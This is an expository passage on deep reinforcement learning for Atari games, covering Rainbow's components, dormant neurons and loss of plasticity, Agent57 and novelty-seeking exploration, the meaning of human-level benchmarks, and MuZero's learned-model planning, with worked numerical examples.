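| Noisy network | 118% | Lower median; large drops in several games, small gains in others |

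The full agent did better than the versions without prioritised replay or multi-step returns in 53 of the 57 games. A component's effect on its own did not reliably predict its effect in combination. For example, adding the duelling network to Double DQN raised the median score by 34 points, but removing it from Rainbow barely changed the median.

Double Q-learning seems to have mattered little because of a side effect of C51. C51 limits Rainbow's predicted returns to at most 10, but the returns it earned from clipped rewards were often higher, so its value estimates were too low. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this limit cancelled the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. If they are right, one part of Rainbow works by introducing an error that offsets another, and no one could tell this from the score alone.

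Rainbow's median of 223% comes from games that began with up to 30 idle moves. When the agents started from positions in human play, Rainbow's median fell to 153%, while DQN's fell from 79% to 68%. Hessel and colleagues treat the gap between the two tests as a sign of how far an agent has overfitted to its own habitual play. By that measure Rainbow overfitted more, losing about 31% of its median compared with DQN's 14%, though it scored higher in both tests.

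### Dormant neurons

Rainbow changes how the agent learns, but the network itself also changes over training in ways that have nothing to do with the game. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many of its units still do anything. For each unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, they averaged the size of its output $h_i(x)$ over many inputs $x$ and divided by the average for the layer:

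$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0, a unit is dormant only if it outputs zero for every sampled input. At 0.1, a unit with an average output of 0.04 in a layer that averages 0.5 is also dormant, since its score is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08.

In DQN, the share of dormant units rose steadily throughout training, and units that went dormant tended to stay dormant. Part of the cause is that DQN's layers replace negative results with zero, and a unit stuck at zero receives no signal that would change its weights. With a different activation function, there were somewhat fewer dormant units, but their share still rose.

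The researchers traced most of the problem to DQN's moving targets. Outside reinforcement learning, they trained a network to classify photographs. The number of dormant units fell while the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the labels were shuffled. They then trained a game-playing network on a fixed set of recorded play, so that the data didn't change. Dormant units still accumulated with the usual targets, and decreased when the targets were random but fixed.

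Sokar and colleagues also removed dormant units during training without lowering the agent's score, so the units were not storing a rarely used skill that these games required. This helps slightly with interpreting the network because it leaves fewer units to explain, but it doesn't show what the active units represent.

### Loss of plasticity and primacy bias

The harm appears when the network has to fit new targets, an ability called plasticity. Sokar and colleagues tested plasticity by training a DQN network with many dormant units and a freshly initialised network to reproduce the outputs of a better DQN agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and accumulated more dormant units. The old network had therefore lost plasticity, but the test does not show that dormancy alone was responsible, because the networks' other weights also differed.

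Their repair, ReDo, provides better evidence. At regular intervals it finds the dormant units, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a revived unit does not affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. The experiments varied the replay ratio, the number of network updates per decision. DQN normally makes one update for every four decisions. Over 10 million frames on 17 games, raising the ratio as high as two updates per decision made ordinary DQN's performance collapse, while DQN with ReDo improved. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead wrecked learning, so the benefit depended on picking the dormant ones. Widening the network helped little and left a similar percentage of units dormant.

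Nikishin and colleagues had observed the same collapse in 2022 and attributed it to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to early experience that damages later learning. More updates per decision mean more passes over the first, unrepresentative games. They periodically reset some of the network's last layers and let them relearn from the replay memory. Each reset discards useful knowledge along with the overfitting, so the agent needs many updates to recover and a memory large enough to relearn from. Sokar and colleagues found that in Atari such resets did about as well as weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and that ReDo did better than both.

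These experiments do not settle which explanation is right. Resetting a layer removes its overfitting but also revives any dormant units in it, so either explanation could account for the success of resets. Overfitting and dormancy may well occur together.

### Why the score curve does not show this

A score curve measures how well the current policy plays. A dormant unit contributes nothing to that policy, so removing it does not change the curve. Dormant units reduce what the network can still learn, but the curve shows this only if the agent later meets something it needs to learn.

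The curve can flatten for different reasons. The agent may have reached the highest possible score, its exploration may have stopped finding new rewards, or it may still be finding them but its network can't fit the new values. The first case needs no fix, the second needs better exploration, and the third needs something like ReDo. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the curve alone, so they have to measure the network's activations or give it a new target to fit.

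Hessel and colleagues, like many others, scored the best version of each agent saved during training, so their table shows an agent's peak even if its performance later fell. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to let an agent keep learning after deployment, since the network may already have lost much of its ability to adapt.

### Later value-based agents

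Some later work kept Rainbow's components but trained on less data. *CURL* (2020) describes a data-efficient version from 2019 with settings tuned for 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames at DQN's usual four frames per decision. That is just under two hours of play, about as long as the human tester practiced.

*Deep Double Q-learning* returns to overestimation, one of the faults that Rainbow was meant to correct. It reports that Double DQN still overestimates in all of the 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge, because its target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. The new method trains two sets of Q-values that share all their hidden layers, and each set learns from targets that use the other's value estimates. Its interquartile mean, the average after discarding the top and bottom quarter of results, was 31% higher than Double DQN's, and it did better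 in 47 games.

Using entirely separate networks for the two sets of Q-values reduced overestimation further, often so far that the values became too low, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. More accurate values evidently do not guarantee better play. Sharing layers seems to help the network learn useful features, even though it makes the errors in the two sets more alike.

Another recent variant, i-DQN (2025), learns a chain of Q-functions so that it can carry out several successive Bellman updates instead of one at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested i-DQN, DQN and C51, each trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, on altered versions of the games. Most of the changes make the games easier for people, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway. Ten years of better value learning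 had raised scores on the original games, but every algorithm still performed worse over the full set of changes. The choice of learning algorithm made less difference than the choice of network architecture or the use of object-based inputs.

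## Agent57: above the human benchmark on all 57 games

DQN's successors kept failing at four Atari games after most of the others had become easy. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns its first points. In Skiing and Solaris, actions affect the score after such a long delay that the agent has trouble connecting the two. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. The agent gets an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a separate mechanism sets the weight of that reward in each episode.

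### Rare rewards and late rewards

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that random exploration in Pitfall loses far more points than it gains, so agents learn to do nothing. Random play averages −229, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

Skiing has the opposite problem. The player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The agent gets its only reward at the end, based on that time, so it gets no immediate sign that it has missed a gate.

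The discount factor determines how much such a late reward counts. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which serves as a rough measure of how many decisions ahead the agent takes into account. At 15 decisions per second, this gives:

| Discount factor | Horizon in decisions | Horizon in playing time | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (DQN) | 100 | 7 seconds | 0.01% |
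| 0.997 | 333 | 22 seconds | 7% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11 minutes | 91% |

A long horizon helps in Skiing, but when the Agent57 team used a discount factor of 0.9999 for every game, learning became very unstable and final scores fell.

### R2D2: replay for an agent with memory

Agent57 builds on R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), which Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play separate copies of the game at once and send their experience to a shared replay memory. A single learner trains the network on this experience and regularly sends the actors the new weights.

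R2D2 also has a short-term memory, an LSTM layer that passes a vector of numbers from each decision to the next. DQN's four frames cover only a fifth of a second, but an LSTM can retain information from much earlier in the game.

This memory makes replay harder, because the learner can't accurately evaluate a stretch of play without knowing what the LSTM held when it began. *Acme* (2020), a paper on a software framework for such agents, describes the solution used in R2D2, one of its examples. R2D2 stores the LSTM's state along with each sequence of play. An older version of the network produced that state, so the learner first runs the current network over the opening part of the sequence without training on it. This "burn-in" brings the memory up to date before training starts on the rest.

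R2D2 beat the human benchmark in 52 of the 57 games, but it still explored by making random moves and never scored above zero in Pitfall.

### Never Give Up: a reward for novelty

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, gave R2D2 a reason to explore. Their agent, NGU, adds an intrinsic reward $r^i$, which the agent's own program calculates, to the extrinsic reward $r^e$, which comes from the game:

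$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta r^i_t$$

The weight $\beta$ determines how much novelty counts. Earlier agents had used similar bonuses, but these disappeared once a situation became familiar. An agent then had no incentive to return to a familiar room, even one with an exit it had never tried. NGU's main bonus resets every episode.

NGU measures novelty by comparing embeddings, vectors that a separate network computes from each screen. If it compared pixels instead, an agent on a busy street could see endless new images by standing still and watching the traffic. The team trained the embedding network to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. Passing traffic doesn't help with that prediction, so training does little to make the network represent it.

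At each step, NGU compares the embedding of the current screen, $f(x_t)$, with those it has stored since the episode began. The bonus is roughly

$$r^{\text{episodic}}_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(f(x_t))}}$$

where $n$ estimates how often the agent has already been in this situation. It adds up the similarities between the current embedding and its nearest neighbours in memory, with an exact match counting as 1. If the memory holds ten exact matches, the bonus is about 0.3. If the ten nearest neighbours all lie at the typical distance, each counts as about 0.001 and the bonus is about 10. The agent thus gets some 30 times as much for the unfamiliar situation.

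Agent57 then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, based on a slower measure of novelty that covers the agent's whole lifetime. One network learns to predict the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are usually poor on screens unlike those seen earlier in training, so a large error indicates novelty. An error two standard deviations above average triples the bonus. As the game becomes familiar, the multiplier falls towards 1, but the within-episode bonus remains.

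To test the embedding, the team built a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, so that the agent would probably never see the same image twice. The maze itself contained no reward. With the trained embedding, NGU explored each branch as far as it could and then backtracked. With an untrained embedding, the agent only avoided the walls and moved back and forth, since the changing colours made every step look new.

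Because the bonus never disappears, it would permanently distort the behavior of an agent trained only on the combined reward. NGU therefore learns 32 policies in one network, with values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3. The policy with $\beta = 0$ is trained only to maximize the game's score, but it shares its weights with the others and can benefit from what they learn. In Pong, an NGU agent with a single novelty-seeking policy scored −9.4, while the version with 32 policies scored 19.6.

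In Pitfall, NGU explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before it received its first reward. It averaged 8,400 points, compared with the human benchmark of 6,464. No earlier agent had scored above zero in the game without demonstrations, hand-made features or other special help. But NGU did worse than R2D2 in several easier games and beat the human benchmark in only 51 of the 57 games.

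### What Agent57 added

NGU used the same network to estimate the value of points and novelty, which can differ greatly in size. The Agent57 team showed the problem in a small test called "random coin". The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty 15-by-15 grid, and touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. The score-seeking policy should go straight to the coin, but a strongly novelty-seeking one should avoid it and visit all the other squares. As the weight on novelty increased, NGU's score-seeking policy had more difficulty collecting the coin.

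Agent57 uses separate networks for the two kinds of value and adds their outputs:

$$Q(s,a) = Q^e(s,a) + \beta\, Q^i(s,a)$$

In theory, training the two parts separately gives the same result as training a single function on the combined reward, but it lets each network adapt to the scale and variability of its own reward. With this change, the score-seeking policy became much more reliable in the coin test. The change also helped in Surround, where capturing the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start, so a novelty-seeking agent does better to keep wandering.

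The team also widened the range of discount factors. Agent57's 32 policies use values from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the highest values, which give the longest horizons, go to policies that put little weight on novelty. Policies that put more weight on novelty can use shorter horizons because novelty bonuses arrive at almost every step.

NGU had divided its playing time equally among its policies. Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandits" of casinos, to choose among them. At the start of each episode, every actor's bandit picks a policy $j$, which then plays the whole episode. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it chooses the policy with the highest value of

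$$\hat\mu_j + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_j}}$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the policy's average game score over recent episodes and $N_j$ is the number of those episodes it played. A policy that averaged 20 points over 100 episodes gets 20.1. One that averaged 19.8 over just 4 episodes gets 20.3, so the bandit tries it again. The calculation covers only the latest 160 episodes because the policies change as the network learns.

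Finally, the team doubled the length of the sequences used to train the LSTM, from 80 to 160 decisions (about 11 seconds of play). This change mattered most in Solaris, where Agent57 averaged 17,254 points with the shorter sequences and 44,200 with the longer ones.

### Results and ablations

The average scores in five difficult games show how the additions complement one another:

| Game | Human | R2D2, discount 0.9999 | NGU with separate networks | NGU with bandit | Agent57 |
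|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,665 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 18,756 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −4,596 | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 14,815 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 44,200 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.5 |

NGU with separate networks did well in Surround but worse than random play in Skiing. NGU with only the bandit mastered Skiing but failed in Surround. Only Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all five games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that R2D2 with the long horizon also passes the benchmark in Skiing, but their table puts it slightly below.

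Two other agents had higher median scores than Agent57 but beat the human benchmark on fewer of the 57 games. R2D2 with a bandit and no novelty reward had a median human-normalised score of 2,358%, compared with Agent57's 1,933%, and beat the benchmark on 54 games. The model-based agent MuZero beat it on 51. In *Agent57*, DeepMind's announcement of the agent, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) argue that averages are a poor measure of general ability. An agent that scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on another eight has a mean of 240%, yet fails completely at two fifths of its tasks. The researchers prefer the 5th percentile, which measures performance on the hardest games. Agent57's 5th percentile score was 117%.

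Agent57 passed the human benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it in the last game, Skiing. At normal speed, that is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with the human tester's two hours of practice.

### MEME: the same benchmark with fewer frames

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced the 78 billion frames Agent57 needed to 390 million, or about 75 days of play. Its agent, MEME, keeps Agent57's novelty reward, family of policies and bandit. MEME trains all 32 policies on every piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that produced it.

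The target network keeps DQN stable but delays the spread of new information, so MEME builds its targets from the current network instead. To prevent runaway estimates, it skips an update if the current estimate is too far from the target network's estimate and the update would push it further away. Suppose the target network's estimate is 10, the current one is 13 and the permitted gap is 2. MEME would skip an update towards 15 but make one towards 9. Building targets from the target network again and removing this safeguard lowered performance more than any other ablation.

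The 200-fold reduction in the title refers to the number of frames each agent needed to pass the human benchmark in its slowest game. For individual games, the reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. MEME reached the human benchmark much sooner than Agent57, but its median score after a billion frames was 1,185%, well below Agent57's final median. Each game still needed a separately trained agent.

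### What "above human" means

*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* reports that DQN reached its "human-level" threshold, 75% of the human score, in 29 games. Agent57 had to reach 100% in every game.

But the human reference is weak and inconsistent. The 2015 paper used a professional games tester, the Agent57 tables refer to an "average human", and Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual baseline a beginner. The reference scores have also changed. Agent57's human reference is about twice the 2015 tester's score in Seaquest, which makes that game harder to pass, but only half the tester's score in Assault, which makes that one easier.

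Toromanoff and colleagues compared the usual reference with world records, which they found for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median world record was about 4,400%. They made a new scale on which the record is 100% and random play is still 0%. Rainbow's published scores had a median of roughly 200% on the usual scale but only 4.2% on the new one. When they retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and other stricter rules, the median fell to 2.6%. An improved version that could play without a time limit reached 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

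The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, since a world record is the best of many attempts by dedicated players, while an agent's score is an average. It still shows that an agent can pass the usual human benchmark and have plenty of room to improve. Toromanoff and colleagues didn't test Agent57, which appeared after their paper. Agent57's median score of 1,933% is less than half the median world record on the same scale, though the two sets of games differ slightly.

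Some of Agent57's victories were narrow even against the usual reference. In Skiing it beat the human by 134 points, with a reported spread of 608 between its runs. In Private Eye it averaged 79,716 to the human's 69,571, with a spread of 29,515. The team also reported the highest average reached at any point in training, which favours the agent when scores fluctuate. "Above the human benchmark on all 57 games" accurately describes these averages, but it doesn't mean that every trained copy would beat the human in every game.

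Agent57's tests did not use sticky actions either. They varied only the start of each game, with up to 30 idle moves. It is therefore unclear how much the agent relied on the emulator's predictability, although Kapturowski and colleagues report similar results for MEME with sticky actions.

Once two agents had outscored the human in every game, researchers could no longer use that goal to distinguish between new methods. Much of the later work instead limits how much agents can play. In the Atari 100k benchmark, agents get only 400,000 frames to learn each of 26 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that its agent, BBF, beat the human reference in 12 of them, and that the model-based EfficientZero did so in 14. BBF scored 371 in Breakout against the human's 30.5, but only 1,173 in Alien against the human's 7,128. Kapturowski and colleagues object that allowing so little play encourages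 researchers to concentrate on games that need little exploration.

Researchers still used the full set in 2025 to compare learning algorithms, as in *Deep Double Q-learning*, while Blüml and colleagues altered the games to make the test harder. Atari is therefore still useful for controlled experiments, but a score above the human reference has become a poor measure of progress.

### Which reward the agent is pursuing

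DQN had one training objective, while Agent57 has 32 and a bandit that can switch between them from one episode to the next. An engineer can look up which policy is playing, its novelty weight $\beta$ and its discount factor, but these numbers do not reliably predict behaviour. In NGU's runs, the policies with the lowest and highest $\beta$ performed almost identically in Q*bert but behaved very differently in Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, the novelty-seeking policy scored higher than the one trained only for points.

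Agent57 may still use a novelty-seeking policy after training, because a bandit also chooses the policy for evaluation, based on score. In the game Hero, this bandit generally chose policies with a high weight on novelty and a short horizon throughout training. Agent57 averaged 114,736 points on Hero, compared with 49,340 for the R2D2 agent that had a bandit but no novelty reward.

Watching the agent play may not reveal whether it is seeking points or novelty. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained NGU without any reward from the game, it still performed above the human level on average across five games, including Pong and Breakout. Staying alive and reaching new situations usually earns points in these games, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was trying to score. The coin test shows that this conclusion could be misleading, because a novelty-seeking policy does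 best by avoiding the point when collecting it would end the exploration.

The incentive also changes within an episode. Entering a room may earn a large bonus the first time and almost nothing the fifth time, even if the screen looks the same. To explain why the agent turned left, an observer would need to know which policy was active, what the LSTM held and which situations were already in the episode's memory. The observer would also need to understand the embedding that determines what counts as new, which comes from a trained network and is itself opaque.

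Agent57's separate networks make part of its decision-making easier to inspect. Suppose going left has an extrinsic value of 5 and an intrinsic value of 1, while going right has values of 4 and 6. With $\beta = 0.3$, the totals are 5.3 for left and 5.8 for right, so the agent goes right, and an engineer can see that novelty made the difference. However, the extrinsic value estimates the points the agent will earn if it keeps following the mixed policy, which may be fewer than it could earn by playing for points alone.

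MEME's design sacrifices some of this clarity for efficiency. Its two value outputs share most of their network, and the training rule corrects only their weighted sum. Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge that the division into extrinsic and intrinsic values therefore "no longer carries a strict semantic meaning". If one output is too high and the other too low, and the errors cancel in the weighted sum, training corrects neither. An engineer who reads the outputs separately could then misjudge how much points and novelty each contributed to the agent's choice.

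## MuZero: planning with a learned model

DQN, Rainbow and Agent57 are model-free, but MuZero learns a model of the game and plans with it. It builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and needs the game's rules to work out the position after each one. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019; published in *Nature* in 2020), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced those rules with a neural network that learns from experience.

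MuZero has much in common with the DQN line. It learns Atari games from screen images, holds each action for four frames and trains on a replay memory. The memory stores up to 25 million decisions, compared with one million for DQN. Its discount factor, 0.997, comes from R2D2. MuZero compresses large values with a reversible formula instead of clipping rewards as DQN does, so it preserves differences in the size of rewards.

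### Three networks

The representation network $h$ turns what the agent has observed into a latent state. In Atari, its input is the last 32 colour images, each 96 by 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions. That is about 1.2 million numbers, which the network reduces to 9,216.

The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The agent can apply $g$ repeatedly to its own output to follow a sequence of imagined actions without producing any images. For each latent state and action, $g$ gives only one next state, even if the real outcome is partly random.

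The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a value, which estimates the future return, and a policy, which gives each action a probability. In symbols:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Here $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions, $r$ for predicted rewards and $s$ for latent states. The index $k$ is the number of imagined steps from the present.

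### One decision, step by step

MuZero chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the promising branches. The root of the tree is the latent state of the current screen. In Atari, the agent then runs 50 simulations, each adding one latent state to the tree.

A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score, until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that point. The score is

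$$\text{score}_a = \bar Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}, \qquad C = c_1+\log\frac{N+c_2+1}{c_2}$$

$\bar Q_a$ is the average return found so far through action $a$, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. $P_a$ is the probability the prediction network assigns to the action, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has taken it from this point, and $N$ is the total of these counts for all actions there. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652, so with only 50 simulations $C$ stays very close to 1.25. The second term of the score is a bonus for actions with a high $P_a$ that the search has rarely tried.

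Suppose the agent can move only left or right, and the search has run five simulations. The lowest and highest values in the tree are 6 and 12:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the network | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Visits | 4 | 1 |
| Average return | 10 | 9 |
| Rescaled return | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Left has the higher average return, but the sixth simulation goes right because the search has tried right only once. The search continues from the latent state it stored on that first try and picks a second action. The dynamics network predicts a reward of 2 for this action, and the prediction network gives the resulting latent state a value of 12. The return from the second action is therefore 2 + 0.997 × 12 ≈ 13.96.

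The search then passes this result back up the tree. The first move to the right had a predicted reward of 0, so its return in this simulation is 0.997 × 13.96 = 13.92. Its average rises from 9 to 11.46, which is higher than left's 10, and the seventh simulation also goes right.

After the simulations, the agent chooses an action according to how often the search visited each one. If the search went left 15 times and right 35 times, the agent moves right with 70% probability. Late in training, the algorithm first raises the counts to the fourth power, which increases that probability to 97%. The agent takes the action and starts a new search from the next real screen, so an error in one imagined future does not carry over directly into the next search.

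### What the training loss leaves out

To train the three networks, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes its first screen. It then applies the dynamics network five times, using the actions that the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what happened:

$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[D_{\text{reward}}(r^k,u^k)+D_{\text{value}}(v^k,z^k)+D_{\text{policy}}(p^k,\pi^k)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

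Each $D$ measures the gap between a prediction for step $k$ and its target.

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with $z$, which in Atari is the discounted sum of ten observed rewards and the search's value estimate for the state after them. The third compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the share of search visits each action received at that step. The last term keeps the weights small. Search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the third term makes the next guess better, which makes the next search more effective.

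MuZero's networks may discard anything that does not help to predict reward, value or policy, and encode the rest in any form. This is because this loss does not compare latent states with the screen, or the latent state that the dynamics network predicts with the one that the representation network produces when the next screen arrives. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting planning process as opaque and find that the latent states generally become less accurate the further ahead the model looks.

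### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state, the Bellman update is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

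Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pair of a policy and a value function from those sets.

For example, suppose an action earns no reward and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A faulty model also predicts no reward, but predicts that the action always leads to state C. One value function assigns 4 to A, 6 to B and 5 to C. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real environment and the faulty model both give an update of 4.95, so they are value equivalent for this function even though the action never actually leads to C. With a second function that assigns 2 to both A and B and 7 to C, the updates differ.

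Each policy or function added to the sets can therefore rule out some false models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model remains. If the number of states is finite and the rewards are known, one can identify the true transitions with a set of policies that covers every action and a set of as many independent functions as there are states.

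Although value equivalence is a weaker requirement, Grimm and colleagues found that in small test environments, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially when the models had little capacity. They conjecture that MuZero applies the same idea, though they acknowledge that this comparison ignores many details. They suggest that MuZero performs well partly because its training covers many policies and many functions.

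Value equivalence also helps explain why MuZero's model is hard to interpret. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Since many different models give the same updates, we can't tell from good play which one the agent has learned. The equivalence also holds only for the chosen policies and functions, so a model that works for one objective may fail if an engineer changes the reward.

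In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a method resembling MuZero's finds a near-optimal controller from a finite amount of data in control problems with linear dynamics and random noise. The proof does not extend to Atari games, which are far from linear. They also found that a model trained on single steps may use inconsistent coordinates from one step to the next, because rotating the latent vectors can leave the predicted costs unchanged. The remedies they suggest include training over several steps, as MuZero does.

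### Results on Atari and board games

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 20 billion frames per Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. Because many copies played at once, training took only 12 hours on 40 of Google's specialised chips. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames. It repeatedly goes back to old positions and searches them again with the latest networks, which gives it better training targets without any further play. The paper compares both versions with the best model-free agents of the time, R2D2 and LASER:

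| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man it averaged 243,401 points, compared with R2D2's 42,282. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. A learned model does not by itself solve the exploration problem. If an agent has never received a reward, it can minimize the reward and value terms of its loss by predicting zero everywhere, leaving the search with no predicted reward to plan towards.

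MuZero's Atari tests did not use sticky actions. In one test, games began with up to 30 idle moves, and in another they began from positions reached in human play. The human starts lowered MuZero's score from 72,276 to 39,302 in Q*bert and from 100 to 57 in Boxing, although its scores in most games remained far above the human reference.

In the board games, MuZero used 800 simulations per move. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. The environment provided the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for positions inside the search tree. The network learned to avoid illegal moves in the tree because such moves never occurred in its training games.

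More search time improved MuZero's play in Go but helped little in Atari. With ten seconds per move, about a hundred times its training allowance, MuZero still played Go as well as a version of AlphaZero that searched with the true rules. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100, and the agent already played well when it followed the policy network with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model is less accurate and that the policy network had already learned most of what it could from search. Researchers have since used MuZero outside games, for example in video compression.

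### How much the search contributes

Search has three jobs in MuZero. It supplies targets for the policy network, it chooses the actions that produce the training data, and it chooses actions in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much each job matters. They used eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, Hero, a small version of Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated bodies that the agent had to control. In the weakest variant, the agent looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and chose actions directly from the policy network. On the scale below, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%:

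| Full search used for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both during training | 90.3% |
| Both during training, and actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. In a separate comparison of trained agents, turning search off at test time lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points, and only Go and one of the control tasks, Acrobot, depended on it strongly. Search trees only two steps deep produced reasonable policies, even in Go and Sokoban. In a later Sokoban experiment, discussed below, a network with no explicit model learned to plan internally.

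Searching much longer than in training could hurt performance. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the model accumulated. But when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, moderate amounts of search raised the median by only about 2 points, so the model's inaccuracy was evidently not the main limit.

The value estimates were another limit. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual search with one that tries every action equally, performance collapsed even with the real simulator, probably because the value network is unreliable for actions the policy would almost never take. The usual search avoids this problem by mostly trying actions the policy rates as likely.

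The same weakness appeared when the researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model helped very little. Searching with the real simulator helped somewhat more, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Planning with a model therefore does not guarantee sensible behaviour in new situations.

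MuZero's search tree shows the action sequences that the agent considered and the rewards it predicted. But in most of these tasks, the policy network could do nearly as well without the search. The tree may then add little to an explanation of the agent's choice, because the main reasons for it lie in the policy network's weights.

### EfficientZero: two hours of play

MuZero performs poorly when it has little experience to learn from. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) adapted it to the Atari 100k benchmark in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Their agent, EfficientZero, makes three changes to MuZero.

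EfficientZero adds a consistency loss, which trains the dynamics network to predict the latent state that the representation network will produce from the next real screen. MuZero's loss doesn't require this match. Rewards are single numbers and often zero, so they give the model little to learn from, whereas a latent state provides hundreds of numbers or more at every step. Even with the added loss, the latent state doesn't have to resemble the screen.

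EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for example, a missed ball will clearly lose the point soon, but the exact frame is hard to predict. Finally, the agent uses its current model to correct value targets that partly reflect an older policy's choices. Rainbow's multi-step returns have the same weakness.

After about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero reached a mean human-normalized score of 194% and a median of 109%, only just above the human reference. Ye and colleagues list DQN at a mean of 220% and a median of 96% after 200 million frames, 500 times as much experience.

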